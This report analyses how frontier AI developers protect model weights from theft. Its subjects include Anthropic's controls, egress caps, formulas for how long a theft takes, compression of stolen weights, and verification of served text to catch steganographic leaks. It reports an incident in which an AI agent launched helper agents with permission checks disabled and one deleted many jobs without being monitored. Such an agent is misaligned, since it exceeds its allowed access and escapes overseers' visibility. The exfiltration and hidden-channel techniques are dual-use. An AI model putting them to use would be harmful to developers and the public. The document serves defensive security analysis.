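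Anthropic designed the programme to stop most attackers without state backing, including corporate spies. It is not meant to stop state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten private groups with state-level resources, or sophisticated insiders. Anthropic wrote that stopping these attackers "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". This aim is close to SL3 on RAND's scale, except that it leaves out the insiders with the most access. The report keeps the definition of a sophisticated insider that Habryka and Karnofsky had argued over, and does not settle whether that definition covers a cloud company's staff.

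The appendix describes controls but gives no results from attempts to break them. It is good evidence of what Anthropic tries to do and which attackers it does not expect to stop, but weaker evidence of how long a capable attacker would need to defeat the controls.

### Model 2

Anthropic's next risk report, published on 14 August 2026, covered Model 2, which the public had not heard of. It was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, the strongest model the company had offered to anyone outside. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, the company said Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions that it trains and evaluates but does not intend to release.

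Staff used Model 2 heavily, although "exploratory" may suggest limited use. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) lists writing software, generating training data and automating other engineering tasks among its uses. The model had not undergone all the tests Anthropic runs before a release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

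The size of Model 2's lead over Mythos 5 depends on the measure. Model 2 scored about 1.5 points higher on Anthropic's general capability index, with wide error bars, and thezvi estimated that this gap represented only about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, however, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent. If the second result is the better guide, Model 2 was the model a rival laboratory would most want to steal, even though customers couldn't buy it.

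Keeping Model 2 off the market reduces the number of places where a thief could find it, because a model that only staff use does not need to be on any of the cloud services that sell Claude. But a model used only internally may still run on another company's machines, and its weights may sit in a rented building.

A company can also restrict access to a model while running the same weights on servers for a public product. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) points out that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation, while its general product, Fable 5, has identical weights and broader blocking filters. Anyone who stole the weights from a server running Fable 5 would therefore also have Mythos 5.

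### What the monitoring missed

The August report also describes an accident on a cluster with very sensitive resources, where an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task. Old instructions caused the agent to start several helper agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of the helpers deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic was not logging this employee's use of AI, and its automatic monitoring did not cover the agents, so staff found out from the missing jobs.

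Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it cannot confirm this because it has no record of what happened. It has since added controls that would very likely block the same shortcut. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use on sensitive clusters, and that it covers only a tiny sample of some kinds of internal traffic.

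The accident is worrying for a company trying to protect its weights because software with an employee's permissions could do real damage on a sensitive cluster and leave no record in the system meant to monitor it. A human intruder using the same account might have been able to do the same. The accident does not show that the agents could read the weights, or that the sensitive resources were weights. Deleting a job is also much easier than getting terabytes past a limit on outgoing data. The monitoring that failed examines how staff and agents use the models. Someone can steal a file from storage without using a model, so detecting that theft depends on separate security logs, which the accident did not test.

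### The contractors

Anthropic also admitted that from May 2025 to April 2026, its filters against help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, which people outside the company used. The Next Web reports that this traffic involved roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Data-labelling vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted these people, and many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers that Anthropic worries about.

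The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the record of what the filters would have flagged, so nobody could spot the gap by looking through the flags. Anthropic later had another model reread every human turn from the period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately tried to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clear misuse.

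None of this traffic contained model weights, and reading the model's answers for eleven months would not bring a contractor any closer to obtaining the weights. The contractors' access matters more for distillation. Anthropic treats about 10,000 transcripts as enough for a successful distillation attack if they also improve the copying model on tasks Anthropic considers high-risk. If each exchange counted as a transcript, four average contractors would together have produced that many.

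A smaller incident on the same platforms was more like a break-in. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model. The key worked for several weeks, and for about two of them it also gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the biological filters. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors did not reach model weights, customer data or the core networks.

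Here the separation between answers and weights held. People obtained a key they should not have had, but it gave them access only to an interface. The longer gap is more worrying because it suggests that Anthropic's knowledge of its own systems is incomplete. The February report did not treat the feedback platforms as a source of risk, although the filters were off when Anthropic published it. The company now sees "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". A company hopefully tracks copies of its weights more closely than contractor chats, but a list of ten controls protects only the paths that its makers know about.

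The August report again excludes state attackers and sophisticated insiders, and Anthropic adds that no frontier developer can currently stop them. It gives three reasons, summarised by ai.rud.is, to expect the problem to get harder. New computing capacity comes from providers whose security varies. Models improve faster than defences, which helps attackers. And as developers check customers more carefully and make distillation harder, stealing the weights becomes more attractive. The last reason weakens the case for any plan that protects only the model's answers, because better protection of the answers would increase the incentive to steal the weights.

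### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral tested part of Anthropic's internal separation without being asked. It set AI agents to look for a way into the company. According to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026), the agents got into Anthropic's business systems through other companies' software in under twelve hours.

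The flaws were in administrative and sales software. According to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), citing the *Washington Post*, the agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal Slack chats. Anthropic replied that the intrusion had reached only limited information from its IT, sales and personnel systems, and had not compromised the weights, the source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It said it had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and had blocked the access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating what the findings meant for national security.

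This is decent evidence that a connected company can keep its weights separate from its office software. An attacker can take over the sales system and still not have the model, which is a better result than the basic objection to connected machines would suggest. But if a startup's agents need less than half a day to get through the outer layer, a developer should assume that serious attackers are regularly inside it and count only the barriers behind it as protection.

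The case provides little evidence about those inner barriers, because Anthropic stopped the agents on the day it identified them and the public accounts do not show a sustained attempt to move from the business systems to the weights. A state intelligence service would more likely have tried to stay undetected and read Slack messages and meeting transcripts. These can reveal which engineers have access to the weights and who approves their requests, and the service could then try to deceive or recruit those people. They can also contain research ideas, which a thief can use without the weights.

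### When a model is worth more inside than outside

Anthropic still sells its best-known models to millions of people, but Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft SL5 standard for a company that is close to automating AI research completely. They assume that such a company's models gain more and more of their value from doing research internally, until this matters more than serving customers. Internal research may be worth more than sales because it can improve the company's later models.

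The evidence so far suggests that AI is increasingly speeding up AI research, but it doesn't yet show that this help is worth more to a company than selling its models. In August, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not twice as fast. In November, the evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Neither finding compares the value of that help with the revenue a company gives up by withholding its models. Model 2 shows only that a developer will use a model heavily internally without planning to sell it.

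If the premise holds, declining to release a model is a much weaker security measure than it seems. It removes the customers, the cloud sales platforms and some of the sites. The inference machines remain because research agents need many model outputs. The engineers who maintain those machines, the checkpoints, and the links to code and data also remain. An unreleased model is also more valuable to a thief, because competitors cannot rent access to it. The draft standard therefore covers internal deployment in the same air-gapped network as training.

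Internal use is easier to isolate than customer use in one respect, because staff can go to a secure room, use managed machines and wait for approvals, while customers will not. But the habits described above make isolation harder. An agent that writes code using public libraries, current web pages and a dozen internal tools becomes less useful when an operator cuts those connections.

### What the law asks

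Rules in California and the European Union now partly cover developers' internal use of their models. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised transfer or modification by insiders or outsiders, and how they manage risks from internal use. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

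The Act does not set a security level, so a company could comply by honestly describing a modest programme and following it. A developer must publish a report on a specific new model only when it makes that model available to others, so a model like Model 2 does not trigger this duty. The theft of weights counts as a "critical safety incident", which the company must report, only if it results in death or injury. A foreign service that quietly copied a model might cause neither for years.

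The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties. Signatories state which attackers their security for model weights should withstand, including insiders and outside groups without state backing. They keep a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and harden the interfaces through which staff reach them. They also report serious security breaches, including theft of weights, whether or not anyone is hurt. The code covers a model's whole life, including the time before release. It is less clear how far the code binds a company that never puts a model on the European market, because the AI Act is built around models that are on the market.

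Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation that would require a risk assessment, covering security among other things, each time a company starts training a frontier model or starts using one internally. The legislation would also let governments block internal deployments that put the public at unacceptable risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports both ideas but expects disputes over what counts as unacceptable because the science of assessing these risks is immature.

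### The 14-day wait

Amodei also announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors. The wait is meant to give people time to examine a model before it can speed up its own replacement. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days for the industry as a whole and said Anthropic might extend its shorter wait.

Lifland estimated that keeping to a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. Both estimates come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, and neither concerns theft.

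The wait restricts what staff do with a model but not where the weights are kept, so engineers can copy them to inference machines on the first day for evaluation. Someone who stole the weights that day could ignore the wait and set the model to work on AI research two weeks before Anthropic did, or up to three months before under the longer version. A waiting period therefore makes early protection of the weights more valuable. It would fit well with keeping them isolated until it ends, if the evaluators could work in the isolated environment.

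Anthropic also announced that day that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the time was mainly for improving the model's alignment and the security of its weights. The Straits Times reported that the delay had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that the company had put off the full internal deployment of one frontier model. We can't tell from the count how serious the issues were or how many could have given an attacker a path to the weights. But Anthropic would have had little reason to delay a training run to repair its staff's systems if it had expected isolated training or restricted release to be enough to protect the weights.

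## Outbound data limits and how long a theft takes

An intruder who gets past every login and approval still has to move a few terabytes of weights out of the building, which takes time. A developer can make this take much longer by capping how much data may leave. This cap, called an egress limit, is one of the few defences that could keep working after an intruder has taken full control of the serving machines.

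### Large weights, small answers

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, credit the researcher Ryan Greenblatt with proposing in 2024 that developers hold uploads from their servers to the minimum that customers need. The idea depends on a difference in size:

1. A thief who wants emails or source code may need only megabytes or gigabytes. A thief who wants a frontier model's weights usually needs terabytes.
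2. A language model's legitimate output is mostly text, which is tiny. A page of 500 English words takes up about three kilobytes, so two terabytes would hold more than 600 million pages.
3. An operator can therefore set the cap a little above the volume of text that customers receive, and still serve them all.
4. An intruder on the server can send out no more than the cap allows, however good the break-in was.

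The fourth step holds only if the intruder cannot change the cap, so a separate device has to enforce it. That device has an easy job. It counts bytes and does not need to understand them, which makes it simpler to build securely than software that tries to recognise stolen data. (Thiergart and colleagues' draft SL5 standard would enforce its caps in hardware.)

A cap on outbound data is useful even if it only slows a theft. If the theft takes weeks, the defenders have weeks to notice it and cut the link. Sending at the full permitted rate would crowd out customers' answers or produce a strange traffic pattern, so a thief who wants to avoid notice has to use only a small part of the capacity and wait longer.

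### Anthropic's egress controls

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit the flow of data out of the environments where weights are kept. Security systems can block traffic when its volume suggests a theft. The controls were among more than 100 security measures. Anthropic described most of these measures as established practice elsewhere, but called the bandwidth controls experimental.

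Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes outbound data limits that were not yet as tight as the company wanted. Anthropic expected to tighten them "over time" until even an attacker who had compromised much of its systems would find it very hard to finish stealing the weights before being detected. The work had already helped staff learn what data was leaving and why, which they had to know before they could cap it. Anthropic also saw the limits as preparation for air-gapped networks, which it thought might eventually be necessary for the weights.

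Anthropic's later statements add little detail. In February 2026 it described the controls as making the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect, a more modest claim than the one it hoped to make eventually. The caps were still on its list in August, but ai.rud.is notes that the company redacted caveats on six of the ten listed controls without identifying the six. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that it doubted air-gapped networks were feasible within a year or two. By October it had run work in prototype environments to measure the lost productivity, and it planned to put some inference systems in isolated environments soon.

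Anthropic's public descriptions don't give the size of its egress caps, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take. Outsiders also can't tell whether the caps apply everywhere the weights are. Anthropic requires its cloud partners to have security controls equivalent to its own. Its examples include audit logs, penetration tests and protections against insiders, but not egress limits, though the list may be incomplete. A cap at Anthropic's own sites would not protect a copy on a partner's servers.

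### Calculating the time

Brown and colleagues put the idea into a formula. Their imagined thief has taken over an inference server and can read the unencrypted weights, but works remotely and cannot carry out a disk. The defender inspects outgoing traffic, so the thief has to hide the stolen data inside ordinary-looking answers sent to accounts that the thief controls. The time to steal the model is then

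T = M ÷ (E × N × s × k)

where

- T is the time in days
- M is the size of the model
- E is the amount of data that each user receives per day
- N is the number of user accounts the thief controls
- s is the share of that data in which the thief can hide something
- k is the compression factor, meaning how many times smaller the thief can make the weights before sending them.

Brown and colleagues put the compression term in the numerator, as a number below one, so their 1/32 is the same as k = 32 here.

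They also assume a fixed chance p that the defender detects the theft on any given day. The thief's chance of finishing a T-day theft undetected is then (1 − p)^T, which shrinks with every extra day.

Their inputs describe a model like GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each, or 3.6 terabytes. The thief controls 200,000 accounts, which is 0.2 percent of an assumed 100 million daily users, and can use a tenth of the data those accounts receive. Both figures are upper limits. The formula then gives these times:

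| What each user receives per day | Without compression | With 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same, plus one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same, plus half an hour of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same, plus half an hour of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

Sending each user one image per day speeds up the theft 51 times, more than the 32-fold compression does. An egress limit therefore works best for a model that sends only text. Brown and colleagues suggest separating the language model's servers from the systems that produce pictures and sound, so that only a small amount of text has to leave the machines that hold the valuable weights.

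If the chance of detection is 0.1 percent per day, a thief who is limited to text and cannot compress the weights has about a 0.25 percent chance of finishing unnoticed. Compressing the weights raises that chance to 83 percent.

### A two-terabyte model behind a cap

The formula is simpler for a site with a fixed cap, because the cap replaces the amount of data per user and the number of users. If a site can send out 200 gigabytes a day, a thief who used the whole cap would need 10 days to steal the hypothetical two-terabyte model from earlier. If the thief could use only 1 percent of the cap without attracting attention, or 2 gigabytes a day, the theft would take 1,000 days. Sixteenfold compression would shrink the file to 125 gigabytes and the time to 62.5 days. With the same compression, a thief who had access to ten such sites and took a different tenth of the model from each would need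 6.25 days.

| The thief uses 1 percent of the cap | Time | Chance of escaping detection if p = 0.1% a day | If p = 1% a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site, no compression | 1,000 days | 37% | Below 0.01% |
| One site, sixteenfold compression | 62.5 days | 94% | 53% |
| Ten sites, sixteenfold compression | 6.25 days | 99% | 94% |

A cap on outbound data does little without good monitoring. If the chance of detection is 0.1 percent a day, a thief has a better than one-in-three chance of leaking data for almost three years unnoticed. At 1 percent a day, the same attempt would almost certainly be caught. Nobody outside a developer's security team has a sound basis for choosing between these numbers, and Brown and colleagues call their own choice of 0.1 percent highly dependent on the situation. They also acknowledge that a fixed daily chance ignores the extra attention a faster theft would attract.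 A thief can choose how fast to leak data, and the best speed depends on how quickly suspicion rises with volume.

The bottom row of the table somewhat overstates the thief's chances, because it assumes that leaking from ten sites is no more likely to be noticed on a given day than leaking from one. If each site has an independent 1 percent daily chance of catching the leak, ten sites for 6.25 days give the defender as many chances as one site for 62.5 days, and the thief's chance of success falls back to 53 percent. Using ten sites then makes the theft faster but no less likely to be detected. The thief also has to break into all ten, although a flaw in management software they share could give access to every site at once.

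The full-capacity figure deserves more attention than it usually gets because it is the only one that doesn't depend on guesses about stealth. A thief who doesn't mind discovery may use the whole cap and hope to finish before anyone reacts. With one site and no compression, the theft takes at least 10 days. Sixteenfold compression cuts that to 15 hours, and also using ten sites cuts it to an hour and a half. Some companies would need longer than that to get the right people on a call.

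A cap for each site therefore weakens as the fleet grows. Each new site with its own 200 gigabytes increases how much a thief with access to every site can take, while the model stays the same size. An operator could respond by limiting the whole fleet's outbound data and adding an alarm that cuts every site's link when one looks suspicious. But the fleet limit must be at least as large as the customers' total traffic, so if demand grows faster than the model, the protection shrinks even if every cap is set perfectly.

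### How small a stolen model can be

The sixteenfold compression in the example is close to what Brown and colleagues achieved with a small model. Developers already compress weights for serving, but the compressed model must still run quickly, which limits how much they can compress it. A thief can compress the weights further by accepting a badly damaged copy and repairing it later with some additional training. The experiments tested how much further.

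In the main test, Brown and colleagues compressed Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights, to an average of 1.15 bits per weight. After retraining to repair the damage, the model scored 54.9 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 56.5 percent for the original. When compressed to the same size with a leading method designed for serving, it scored 23.5 percent, no better than guessing. The repair used a billion tokens of training data, around 0.01 percent of what the model's makers had used. A model with random weights still scored no better than guessing after the same training, so the original model's ability must have survived in the compressed file.

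Going from 16 bits to 1.15 is about a fourteenfold saving, not sixteenfold as the paper states. With the correct figure, the theft in the example would take 72 days instead of 62.5.

A larger model did worse. Qwen2-7B, with 7 billion weights, fell from 70.5 to 48.5 percent at about 1.5 bits per weight. Guessing gives 25 percent on this exam, so the model lost almost half of its advantage over guessing. It scored 61.2 percent at 2.26 bits and 65.5 percent at 3 bits, which was no better than the existing method. Brown and colleagues had used only a twentieth as much training data for the repair, so some of the loss may come from the limited repair and not from the compression. A state that had stolen a frontier model would use more data for the repair.

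They also found signs that very large models compress better. The 70 billion weights of Llama-3-70B stayed close to their original values when compressed 160-fold, to 0.1 bits each. At that rate the two-terabyte model would fit into 12.5 gigabytes, and a thief could leak it from one site in under a week at 1 percent of the cap. But the researchers measured only how close the weights stayed to the originals. They lacked the resources to test what the compressed model could do, and small errors in a model's weights can make it lose abilities.

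Even the best result may not carry over to a frontier model. The tested models are hundreds of times smaller, and a multiple-choice exam is weak evidence that a compressed model can still complete a day's programming. Compressing to 1.15 bits per weight shrinks the file by a factor of seven if the developer serves the model at 8 bits, but by only 3.5 at 4 bits, because the developer has already compressed it. The thief still has to move 144 gigabytes in either case. The important figure is the size of the smallest file from which a useful model can be rebuilt, and nobody has published it for frontier models.

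Brown and colleagues tried three ways to make such a theft harder or less attractive. Additional training that made the weights less regular made them only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress. A second method keeps changing the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. This might also help against a thief who takes different pieces from different sites. They found an easy way to undo it for a single layer, though recovering a whole model seemed much harder.

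The third method, a watermark, worked best. It hides a short code in the weights that records where and when the copy was made. The code was still readable after further training, and adding it took a tenth of a second on one chip. Brown and colleagues did not test it against someone deliberately trying to remove it. A watermark cannot stop a theft, but a developer who obtained the stolen copy could use it to identify which site had leaked. The developer may never obtain that copy if a foreign intelligence service runs the model on its own machines.

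### Compressing the answers instead

Defenders can use compression too. If answers take up less space, the operator can lower the cap without turning customers away. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, measured how much answers could be compressed. They report compressed size divided by original size, so smaller is better.

| Method | Compressed size ÷ original size | What the customer loses |
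|---|---|---|
| Exact compression with a general language model | 0.18 | Nothing |
| The same, with versions of the model tuned to each topic | 0.09 to 0.10 | Nothing |
| A shorter rewrite, then exact compression | 0.034 to 0.039 | The original wording and some explanation |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 0.0006 to 0.0037 | Often the correct answer |

The exact methods work because a language model is good at predicting text. The sender and receiver have the same small model, and the sender transmits only what that model would not have predicted. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the two exact results come from real chatbot conversations and the other two come from tests in mathematics, science and programming.

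Ten yes-or-no answers are the most striking idea. Anthropic's small model Haiku stays outside the cap, and its much stronger model Opus stays inside:

1. Haiku attempts the problem and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its own solution.
2. Opus answers each question, which takes one bit per answer.
3. Haiku revises its solution in the light of the answers.

The site that holds Opus can run its own copy of Haiku, which will produce the same questions from the same prompt, so the questions don't have to cross the boundary. Only ten bits leave the site, compared with about 18,000 for a full answer to a competition mathematics problem.

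The method often fails. Among problems that Haiku got wrong and a stronger model got right, the method corrected 23 to 72 percent on the easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on the harder ones. The 72 percent comes from only twelve problems. On the hardest exam, the method corrected fewer than one in ten.

Haiku also achieved much of this success without Opus. When Rinberg and colleagues had Haiku answer its own questions, it did nearly as well. On a set of programming tasks, Haiku alone rescued 36 percent of the problems, against 38 percent with answers from Opus. On competition mathematics, Haiku did better alone. The largest benefit from Opus was about nine percentage points, in geometry. Opus had also seen the correct solutions when it answered, which it would not have with a real customer's question. Asking 100 questions instead of ten barely helped, because Haiku tended to check the steps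 of a wrong approach or ask about irrelevant details.

For now, a developer can count on exact compression of roughly tenfold, and perhaps twice that where customers accept terse answers. Exact compression requires both sides to compute identical predictions, and tiny numerical differences between chips can garble everything after the first mismatch. Rinberg and colleagues tried restarting the code at regular intervals to contain the damage, but they regard a robust solution as an open problem. A service that used this method would need some spare capacity under the cap to resend failed answers, and a thief could use that capacity too.

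Compressing the answers tenfold would nearly offset the fourteenfold compression of a 16-bit model. In the example, the cap would fall to 20 gigabytes a day, and stealing a 144-gigabyte file at full capacity would take about a week instead of 17 hours. However, an attacker who can question a model, or who has found other secrets on its servers, could use the same methods to get more information through each permitted bit.

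### Is a day's text larger than a model?

Whether a tight cap is practical depends on how much text leaves each site compared with the size of the model. Developers don't publish either number, but public data allow a rough estimate.

In July 2025, Google was processing about a quadrillion tokens a month, including the text its models read. If a tenth of those tokens were output, at about two bytes each, Google's models wrote nearly 7 terabytes a day. Spread evenly over ten sites (a guess), that is about 700 gigabytes per site. Elon Musk has said that xAI's Grok 4 has 3 trillion weights and its successor 6 trillion. A 3-trillion-weight model takes up 3 terabytes at 8 bits per weight and 1.5 terabytes at 4. So in mid-2025, the text a busy site sent out in a day was probably a quarter to half the size of a large model.

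Traffic has since grown faster than models. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6 times in a year. At that rate, output would increase about ninefold by December 2026 if it kept pace with capacity. Each of the ten sites would now send out about 6 terabytes of text a day, which is one to two times the size of a model with 6 trillion weights (3 to 6 terabytes).

A different calculation gives a similar result. Brown and colleagues assume that each user receives ten pages, or 30 kilobytes, a day. A billion users would receive 30 terabytes a day, or 3 terabytes for each of ten sites.

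These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of five. Google's total covers many models, including small ones that need less protection, so its best model must produce less text than that. Models also write long chains of private reasoning before they answer, and those tokens can stay inside the building. On the other hand, a company with fewer sites would send more text from each, and any pictures or speech would take up far more data than the text.

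The comparison still shows that an operator serving a mass-market model from a few large sites can't rely on the cap alone to delay a thief for months. If a busy site sends uncompressed text, its cap would have to be high enough to let out about one full copy of the model a day. Lossless compression of the text would lengthen that to a week or two, but a thief who can shrink the weights to 1.15 bits each would undo most of the gain.

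A cap on outbound data works much better for a model with fewer users. Suppose 10,000 employees each receive a million tokens a day from a model used only inside the company. That comes to 20 gigabytes a day, and at that limit a thief using the entire allowance would need 100 days to copy out a two-terabyte model. A tight cap is therefore better suited to internal deployment than to a public chatbot, as long as the employees' coding agents don't send large files across the same boundary. A cap also protects a very large model better than a small one. A model with 100 billion weights takes up 50 gigabytes at 4 bits, and could be copied out in six hours under the cap in the first example.

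### What a cap misses

An egress limit covers only the links to which the operator applies it. Most obviously, it does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk. Brown and colleagues exclude physical theft from their calculations, but the compression they report makes it easier too, since 144 gigabytes fit on a memory card the size of a fingernail. A technician who has access to the weights and is not searched at the door can take them out whether a network transfer would need 10 days or 1,000. An operator therefore also needs guards, searches and locked ports, which the landlord controls in a rented building.

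Management networks are a less visible gap. They carry remote repairs, software updates, backups and monitoring, often over connections separate from the one that carries customers' answers, so an operator who caps only the customers' link leaves them open. Logs can be a particular problem because they may be larger than the answers. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days to spot attacks that unfold over many requests. If the serving machines send complete records of prompts and answers to an outside store, the cap must be high enough to let them through. If prompts are nine times as long as answers, as in the estimate for Google, the cap would have to be ten times higher. The operator can avoid this by recording prompts at the gateway, before they enter the capped area, or by keeping the records inside it.

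The fast link that delivers new weights to a serving site can carry them out just as quickly, so a cap on customer traffic achieves little while that link is unrestricted. One-way hardware or physical delivery could close this route at the serving site. However, the store that supplies the weights still has to send out complete models quickly, and an intruder there might add another destination to the list of sites that receive them.

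Outbound data limits give almost no protection to small secrets. An encryption key is typically 32 bytes long, so a thief who has copied the encrypted weights from cloud storage and needs only the key can get it out in a single answer. Source code and notes on training methods may come to a few megabytes, as may an adapter, a small file of adjustments that turns a public model into a company's private one. At 2 gigabytes a day, even a 100-megabyte adapter would take little more than an hour to steal.

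An intruder who controls the servers could also leave the weights where they are, run the model there without the developer's filters or logs, and send out only the answers. This is worse for the intruder than having a copy, because the access ends when the developer discovers it. But the answers are as small as those sent to customers, so a cap on outbound data that lets customers' text through will let them through as well.

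## Checking that served text came from the model

A developer can close or narrow most routes out of a serving site, but not the one that carries answers to paying customers, because any egress limit has to let those answers through. An intruder who controls a server therefore always has that route open.

Raw pieces of the weights would look like gibberish in a chat window, so a simple filter could catch them. But a model usually has several reasonable ways to continue a sentence, and a compromised server could choose among them in a way that encodes stolen data. An accomplice with a customer account could then recover the data from the wording, while anyone else reading the answers might notice nothing. Security researchers call this steganography, the hiding of information in innocent-looking material.

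Inference verification, which means recomputing served answers on a trusted machine, is a defence against this. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, worked out how much it could slow a theft. (Rinberg also led the later work on compressing answers.)

### Recomputing an answer

A language model gives every possible next token a score. To vary the answers, common serving software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value from which a program generates a long, repeatable sequence. With the same model, prompt and seed, the same token should win every time. The check uses this:

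1. A trusted system commits to a seed for each request, so the server cannot choose its own.
2. The server writes the answer using that seed.
3. A trusted gateway records the prompt, answer, seed and model version in a log that nobody can alter later.
4. A separate verification server picks logged answers at random and works out which token should have won at each position.
5. It scores each mismatch by how far the served token fell short of the winner.
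6. Security staff investigate if the mismatches are too frequent or too large.

At each position, the verifier takes the served text up to that point as given. Otherwise a single different word would change the rest of the recomputed answer, and everything after it would look wrong. This also makes checking faster than writing, because a machine that already has the whole answer can process all its positions at once. Rinberg and colleagues put the speed at three to ten times that of writing. Checking every answer would then add 10 to 33 percent to the computing used to write them, plus the computing needed to process the prompts again.

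A developer can also check a sample instead of every answer. If 1 percent of answers carry stolen data, a random sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a random sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100. The thief must not be able to predict which answers will be sampled, or the thief will put the stolen data in the others.

### Why honest machines disagree

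A single mismatch doesn't prove that something is wrong, because machines that are working properly can get different results from the same calculation. Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

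AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel. The order of addition depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the server is handling, so token scores differ slightly from run to run. This rarely matters, but if the two leading tokens score 7.31 and 7.30, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly when answers were recomputed with the same seed. Where tokens differed, there were usually only two or three candidates. A busy commercial service may be noisier than a laboratory machine. When Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's 4o-mini the same prompt and seed 1,000 times, the responses split at about 5 percent of the points they reached. Responses from a Llama model on the researchers' own machine split at only 0.2 percent.

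A thief who wants to go unnoticed can hide data only where the verifier would accept more than one token. A position with one acceptable token carries no hidden information, a position with two carries at most one bit, and a position with eight carries at most three. If 98% of positions allow only one token and the other 2% allow two, the thief gets at most 0.02 bits per token on average. Without a check, the thief could choose any token from a vocabulary of about 150,000, and each token would carry about 17 bits.

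### The 200-fold slowdown

Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 billion to 30 billion weights. Each model answered 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations, using up to 500 tokens per answer. The researchers calculated the most information that any attacker could hide in tokens that would pass the check, but did not build an attack.

The first test scores tokens by how plausibly rounding could explain them, but about 0.1 percent of honest tokens from the largest model got the worst possible score. A second test therefore labels a token with a bad score "suspicious" if it is among the model's own top choices (the top eight in the main results) and "dangerous" if it is not.

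With this rule, the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could leak less than 0.5 percent of the theoretical maximum, or about 0.09 bits per token. Stealing a model would then take more than 200 times as long. In the researchers' example, where a site sends out 1,000 gigabytes of text a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one.

The 200-fold figure somewhat overstates the check's benefit, because it assumes a thief who would otherwise use all 17 bits per token and so send gibberish. A careful thief would keep the text fluent even without the check. If fluent text had room for two hidden bits per token, the check would slow that thief only about 23-fold. However, 0.5 percent is an upper bound, and a real attack would probably leak less. Kezins (2026), in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, found roughly the same 200-fold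 slowdown on ordinary prompts, but only 60- to 118-fold when the attacker also chose the prompts.

The paper gives two different false-positive rates (the share of honest tokens that the check wrongly flags). The rate is below 10⁻², or 1 percent, in the abstract, but 10⁻² *percent*, or 0.01 percent, in the list of contributions. The lower figure is probably right. The paper's graphs plot the rate in percent, so the abstract seems to be missing a percent sign. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) also read the rate as 0.01 percent in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*.

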